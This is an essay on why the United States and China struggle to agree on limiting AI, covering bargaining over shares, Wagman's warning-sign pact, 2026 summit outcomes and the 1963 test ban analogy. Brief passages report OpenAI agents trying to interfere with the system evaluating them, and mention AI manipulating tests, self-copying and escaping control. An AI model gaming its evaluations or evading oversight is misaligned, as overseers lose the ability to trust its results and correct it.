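Inspections and threats only help once governments have signed an agreement. The MIRI draft and Plan A both require the United States and China to sign first, and each country will compare the terms with what it expects to gain by racing. Even if both governments were equally afraid of losing control of AI and believed all the figures in each other's declarations, they could still fail to agree because each thought the deal favoured the other.

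### What they would bargain over

Friedman lists questions that a shared fear does not settle, including who keeps the technological lead, who gets access to frontier research, who sets the limits, and who inspects sites with military links. The table is a rough guess at each government's starting position.

| | Washington would probably want | Beijing would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| **The lead** | Limits that preserve the present gap | Time and chips to close it |
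| **Research** | To keep American methods away from China | Access to those methods |
| **Limits** | The same percentage cut for both | The same absolute limit for both |
| **Military sites** | Wide access in China, little at home | Few foreign inspectors near its army |

Even a limit that sounds neutral can favour one side. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop at a level of capability that American companies reach in March, when Chinese companies are eight months behind. The Chinese companies can carry on until November, by which time they have caught up. If everyone has to stop on the same day in March instead, the American companies keep their lead. Both rules hold the world's most capable AI at the same level, so neither is preferable on safety grounds, but the first gives China most of what it wants and the second does the same for the United States.

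Plan A would leave countries more to share than a halt would, because the world would keep building data centres. On Davidson's figures, the American share of AI computing falls by more than half by 2040, while countries other than the United States and China gain the most, rising from 12% to 45%. But total computing grows so much that the United States would still have more than 4,000 times as much as it started with. A government that cared only about medicine and incomes would accept this, but one that feared defeat would also consider that its computing advantage over China had fallen from ten to one to less than two to one.

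Military sites are hard to negotiate over because neither the United States nor China wants to show the other what its armed forces have. Negotiators could exempt a fixed number of chips on each side, but the number would have to be small, since 3,200 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as military, because the Pentagon rents computing from commercial cloud companies and Chinese policy encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology.

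### Why the same terms attract one side and repel the other

Friedman thinks Plan A avoids the bargaining problem by giving China most of what it would ask for. Chinese companies get the published algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These concessions are also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Keeping a decisive American lead would please Washington but look like containment to Beijing. Better verification doesn't solve this, because showing that a country has kept its promises doesn't give it a reason to go on keeping them.

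A simple calculation shows when this objection is right. Suppose each government values an outcome by multiplying the chance of avoiding catastrophe by its own share of the gains. The chance of catastrophe is *r* without a deal and *d* with one. A government that expects a share *s* from racing will then accept a share *s′* in a deal only if

(1 − *d*) × *s′* > (1 − *r*) × *s*.

The table assumes that a deal lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5%.

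| Chance of catastrophe without a deal | What each side expects from racing | Smallest share the US would accept | Largest US share China would accept | Room for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Both expect the US to get 80% and China 20% | 67% | 83% | Yes |
| 20% | The US expects to get 90%, and China expects to get 40% | 76% | 66% | No |
| 50% | The US expects to get 90%, and China expects to get 40% | 47% | 79% | Yes |

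When both governments are overconfident, the shares they expect add up to 130%, and at a 20% risk of catastrophe no division satisfies them both. Inspectors can't fix that, but they can help somewhat by making a deal safer. Even if the two sides agree about who would win, a poorly verified deal that leaves a 15% chance of catastrophe narrows the range of acceptable American shares from 67–83% to 75–81%. A much greater fear of catastrophe helps more, and can make a deal possible even when both sides are overconfident.

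Plan A relies on that fear. According to Friedman, it answers doubts about China by arguing that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't yet appreciate how much superintelligence matters and will change its mind when the stakes become obvious. Friedman objects that this treats a disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI in an international consortium that exposes secret research, constrains the army and weakens the Party. The calculation leaves out these losses, and if they are large enough, fear alone may not produce a deal.

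Friedman also argues that Plan A gives each country the other's strengths, with the American government suddenly directing private companies as Beijing can and the Chinese government becoming as open to auditors as an American company. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union all control something the plan needs and would have their own demands, which could include security guarantees, exemptions or a share of the profits. Plan A expects worldwide participation to be "surprisingly easy".

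They are less confident about the plan as a whole, and their individual estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3% to 15%. The plan can be worth working for even at low odds. If a well-run Plan A raised the chance of a great future by 75 percentage points, as one author estimates, a 10% chance of achieving it would add as much as 7.5 points, which is a lot when the alternative may be extinction. But this calculation leaves out the chance that a failed attempt makes things worse, and any more modest agreement that governments might have reached instead.

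Friedman would start with modest measures, including mutual notification of important activities, limited access to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for specific catastrophic capabilities, and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. Each concession would be reversible, and domestic laws would help the arrangement survive a change of leaders. This approach resembles the early stages that Scher and colleagues outline, and has the same drawback of taking time.

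Relief from export controls may also be worth less to China than it used to be. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that these companies had ordered few H200s while China built up its own industry. Better chips would probably appeal more to Beijing, but Washington is least willing to sell those.

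### A pact between countries that don't trust each other

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same rivalry. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that the two governments only need to agree on which catastrophes to avoid, not on privacy, censorship or the values AI should have. Neither benefits from AI that copies itself without permission, evades oversight or helps someone cause a biological disaster.

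She would have the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps must slow or stop if those signs appear before the safeguards are ready. The agreement would not set a permanent limit on the speed of development. Her examples of warning signs include a rapid rise in the amount of research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and an unusual jump in computing. Verification could be imperfect as long as it made cheating risky and expensive enough that complying was the better choice.

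The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a government values successful cheating at 100. If inspectors catch half of cheats, the penalty must exceed 100, but if they catch 90%, a penalty of just over 11 is enough. Penalties can work when the prize is ordinary, but if a government believes the prize is permanent dominance, no realistic penalty is large enough, and the other side has to detect the project early enough to stop it.

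Wagman used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards in the same field. The FATF shows how rivals can police one another without much trust. Its members, including the United States and China, examine each other's laws and banks, and the FATF publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks elsewhere wary of doing business with them. The FATF put Israel on its blacklist in June 2000. Israel passed a law against money laundering that summer and came off the list two years later.

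The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has never blacklisted the United States or China, the two countries an AI pact most needs to restrain. A small country changes its laws to avoid blacklisting because it can't do without the banks of larger ones. Neither superpower depends on anyone else to that extent, though each can still hurt the other by withholding chips or rare earths.

One clear advantage of Wagman's proposal over Plan A is that nobody has to decide today how to divide the gains of the next ten years. The question remains, though, because the country in the lead will normally see the warning signs first, so American companies would probably have to brake while Chinese ones caught up. Some of the signs have arguably appeared already. AI does a growing share of the research at leading American companies, and Wagman points out that in July OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with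 the system evaluating them. A government that signed now might therefore have to brake almost immediately, which is much harder to accept than a promise to brake one day.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw the new round as a chance to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. It began in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

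Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
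| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Incidents** | A channel for communicating about "SI incidents" | A channel for communicating about "AI incidents" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese account uses "AI" throughout. The difference in wording hardly matters for a dialogue, but a treaty would require both governments to define a training run the same way.

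Neither account describes limits on training, research or chips, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts cited by CBS News saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

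The incident channel could be the most useful part if officials work out what it is for. Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify. As late as 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without agreed rules, American officials might have considered the attack on Hugging Face a domestic matter, while Chinese officials might have expected a call within the hour because people use the platform all over the world.

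It is less clear what happened to the exchange planned for November. On 8 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning declined to give a date and referred reporters to the department in charge, according to the Chinese news report *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from 华尔街见闻. On 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

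Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought "at least minimum guardrails" would be good, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as planned for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session. The American wording, "by November", could include the leaders' own conversation, but the Chinese wording suggests a round that may not have happened.

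The meeting produced one fairly specific promise. Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise is worth having, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping it, and it concerns how armies use AI rather than how capable AI becomes. In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

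Because AI is on the agenda of the trade talks, negotiators can exchange a concession on chips for one on rare earths, but a dispute over tariffs can also delay the AI dialogue. George Chen, a consultant interviewed in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks the two sides may begin with easier subjects, such as farm goods, to build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

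### China's position and how it ranks the risk

Chinese officials consistently call for more cooperation than the Trump administration does. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi says the two countries have the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, and should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards". China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Giving the UN that role would give a vote to many developing countries that want access to AI more than limits on it, and it fits badly with the MIRI draft, in which two governments hold all the votes.

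A commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, goes into more detail. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes three subjects for the November talks:

- what counts as a major risk, and which behaviour means that a model is seriously out of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if it doesn't
- how to bring more countries into the discussion

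The commentary treats escaped and uncontrolled models as a real possibility and calls for consequences for governments that fail to report them. Neither the United States nor China has publicly agreed to that much. The commentary also quotes California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggests California could act before Washington and build trust from there. California has signed climate agreements with China. However, the US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so California could share safety standards but not negotiate a halt.

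All this shows that Beijing takes loss of control seriously enough to discuss it, but not how much it would give up to prevent it. Official statements nearly always mention development alongside safety. Wang wants rules that promote "common prosperity" as well as "common security", and neither his remarks nor the commentary includes an offer to slow training. China's domestic rules suggest similar priorities. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering certain chatbots to the public, but the rules mainly cover content, including anything that might threaten the state. Friedman adds that the Party sees technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, and AI as a tool for keeping society stable.

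China may be calling for restraint because it is behind and would gain from any slowdown. That motive wouldn't make its offer worthless, since a country can keep a deal it wanted for selfish reasons. A better test would be a proposal that requires China to give something up, such as a limit on its own training runs in exchange for an equal American limit. The United States has not made such an offer because Trump opposes strong controls, so China has not had to accept or reject one.

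### Efforts beyond the two powers

Other governments became more active after the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared in the week of Xi's visit to Washington that AI must stay under human control. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council that same week and asked for common testing standards.

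Three larger initiatives followed in November, from France (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026), the UN (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026) and Britain (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

| Initiative | Who is behind it | What it asks for | What it binds anyone to do |
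|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Nothing enforceable; it has no deadlines or common risk limits |
| UN request, 23 November | Secretary-General António Guterres | A global framework within a year, with independent oversight | Nothing yet |
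| Manchester Compact, 30 November | British Prime Minister Andy Burnham | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks | Nothing yet; Britain will promote it as G20 president in 2027 |

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the framework. Britain's plan benefits from the fact that the United States and China both belong to the G20, but the group works by consensus and normally produces statements, not treaties. These efforts could still be useful if they settle practical matters, such as what an incident report should contain. Washington and Beijing could then adopt the results without appearing to give in to each other.

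### Voters, markets and short terms in office

In October 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. But someone can think so because of lost jobs, children's homework or electricity bills, and still not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Opinions also tend to change once people see what a policy would cost them. AI companies make up much of the American stock market, so a halt would hurt pension savings on the day it was announced.

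Leaders who limit AI would face the consequences long before they got any credit. Everyone would notice a fall in the stock market, but nobody can point to a catastrophe that an agreement prevented. Ng's article suggests that other policies offer leaders more in the short term. The Republicans had just lost heavily in the midterm elections, including in farming states, and Chen thought a farm deal with China could help Trump there.

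Both presidents will also eventually leave office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his term ends in January 2029. A treaty would bind his successor more firmly than a personal understanding, but it would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Trump could make an agreement without the Senate, as President Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president could abandon it as easily. Xi has no term limit and no opposition party, so he can commit China more quickly, but outsiders would find it harder to see whether China is keeping its commitment or who might reverse it.

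Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects that, for now, competition between the United States and China will outweigh their shared wish to avoid a catastrophe. Both countries have praised AI as a means of competing, she told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

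### How rivals agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 shows that states can agree to limit weapons testing even when they trust each other very little. Under it, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1954 | Fallout from an American test hits a Japanese fishing boat, and a crewman later dies |
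| 1958 | Scientists from both blocs study how to detect tests; the three powers open talks and suspend testing |
| September 1961 | The Soviet Union resumes testing, and the United States follows |
| August 1962 | The United States and Britain propose a partial ban, and the Soviet Union rejects it |
| October 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis brings the superpowers close to nuclear war |
| June 1963 | President Kennedy announces that the United States will not be the first to resume atmospheric tests; the superpowers set up a hotline |
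| July 1963 | Negotiators in Moscow agree on a treaty in ten days |
| October 1963 | The treaty takes effect after the Senate approves it by 80 votes to 19 |

Fear of nuclear fallout, which had contaminated milk, and fear of war after the Cuban Missile Crisis helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. But both had been frightened before without reaching an agreement. They had spent years negotiating a ban on all tests, and couldn't settle how many inspections each would allow to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In Moscow, they left underground tests out of the treaty. Each could detect most of the remaining tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to admit inspectors.

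The treaty also let both sides keep what they most wanted. They could go on developing weapons through underground tests, and neither had to accept a permanent disadvantage. Kennedy won over his generals by promising an active underground testing programme and readiness to resume other tests if the Soviet Union cheated. In terms of the earlier calculation, the treaty reduced a shared danger while barely changing either side's share.

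That is also why it achieved less than its supporters had hoped. The superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb the following year. States did not adopt a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it has still not taken effect, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

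An AI agreement modelled on the 1963 test ban treaty would cover only what each side can see for itself. It might ban training at the largest data centres, which satellites and power records can reveal, and leave smaller sites alone. The United States and China could sign that much sooner than the MIRI draft or Plan A. But the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which were less urgent to ban because they spread far less fallout than tests in the atmosphere. With AI, a smaller site might produce the same dangerous system as a large one, particularly now that some frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

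Governments took more than nine years to get from the fallout that hit a Japanese fishing boat in 1954 to the test ban treaty of 1963. That is discouraging, because the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But once the Cuban missile crisis had made leaders want an agreement, the final talks took only ten days, because scientists had already spent years on detection and a draft treaty had existed since the previous summer.
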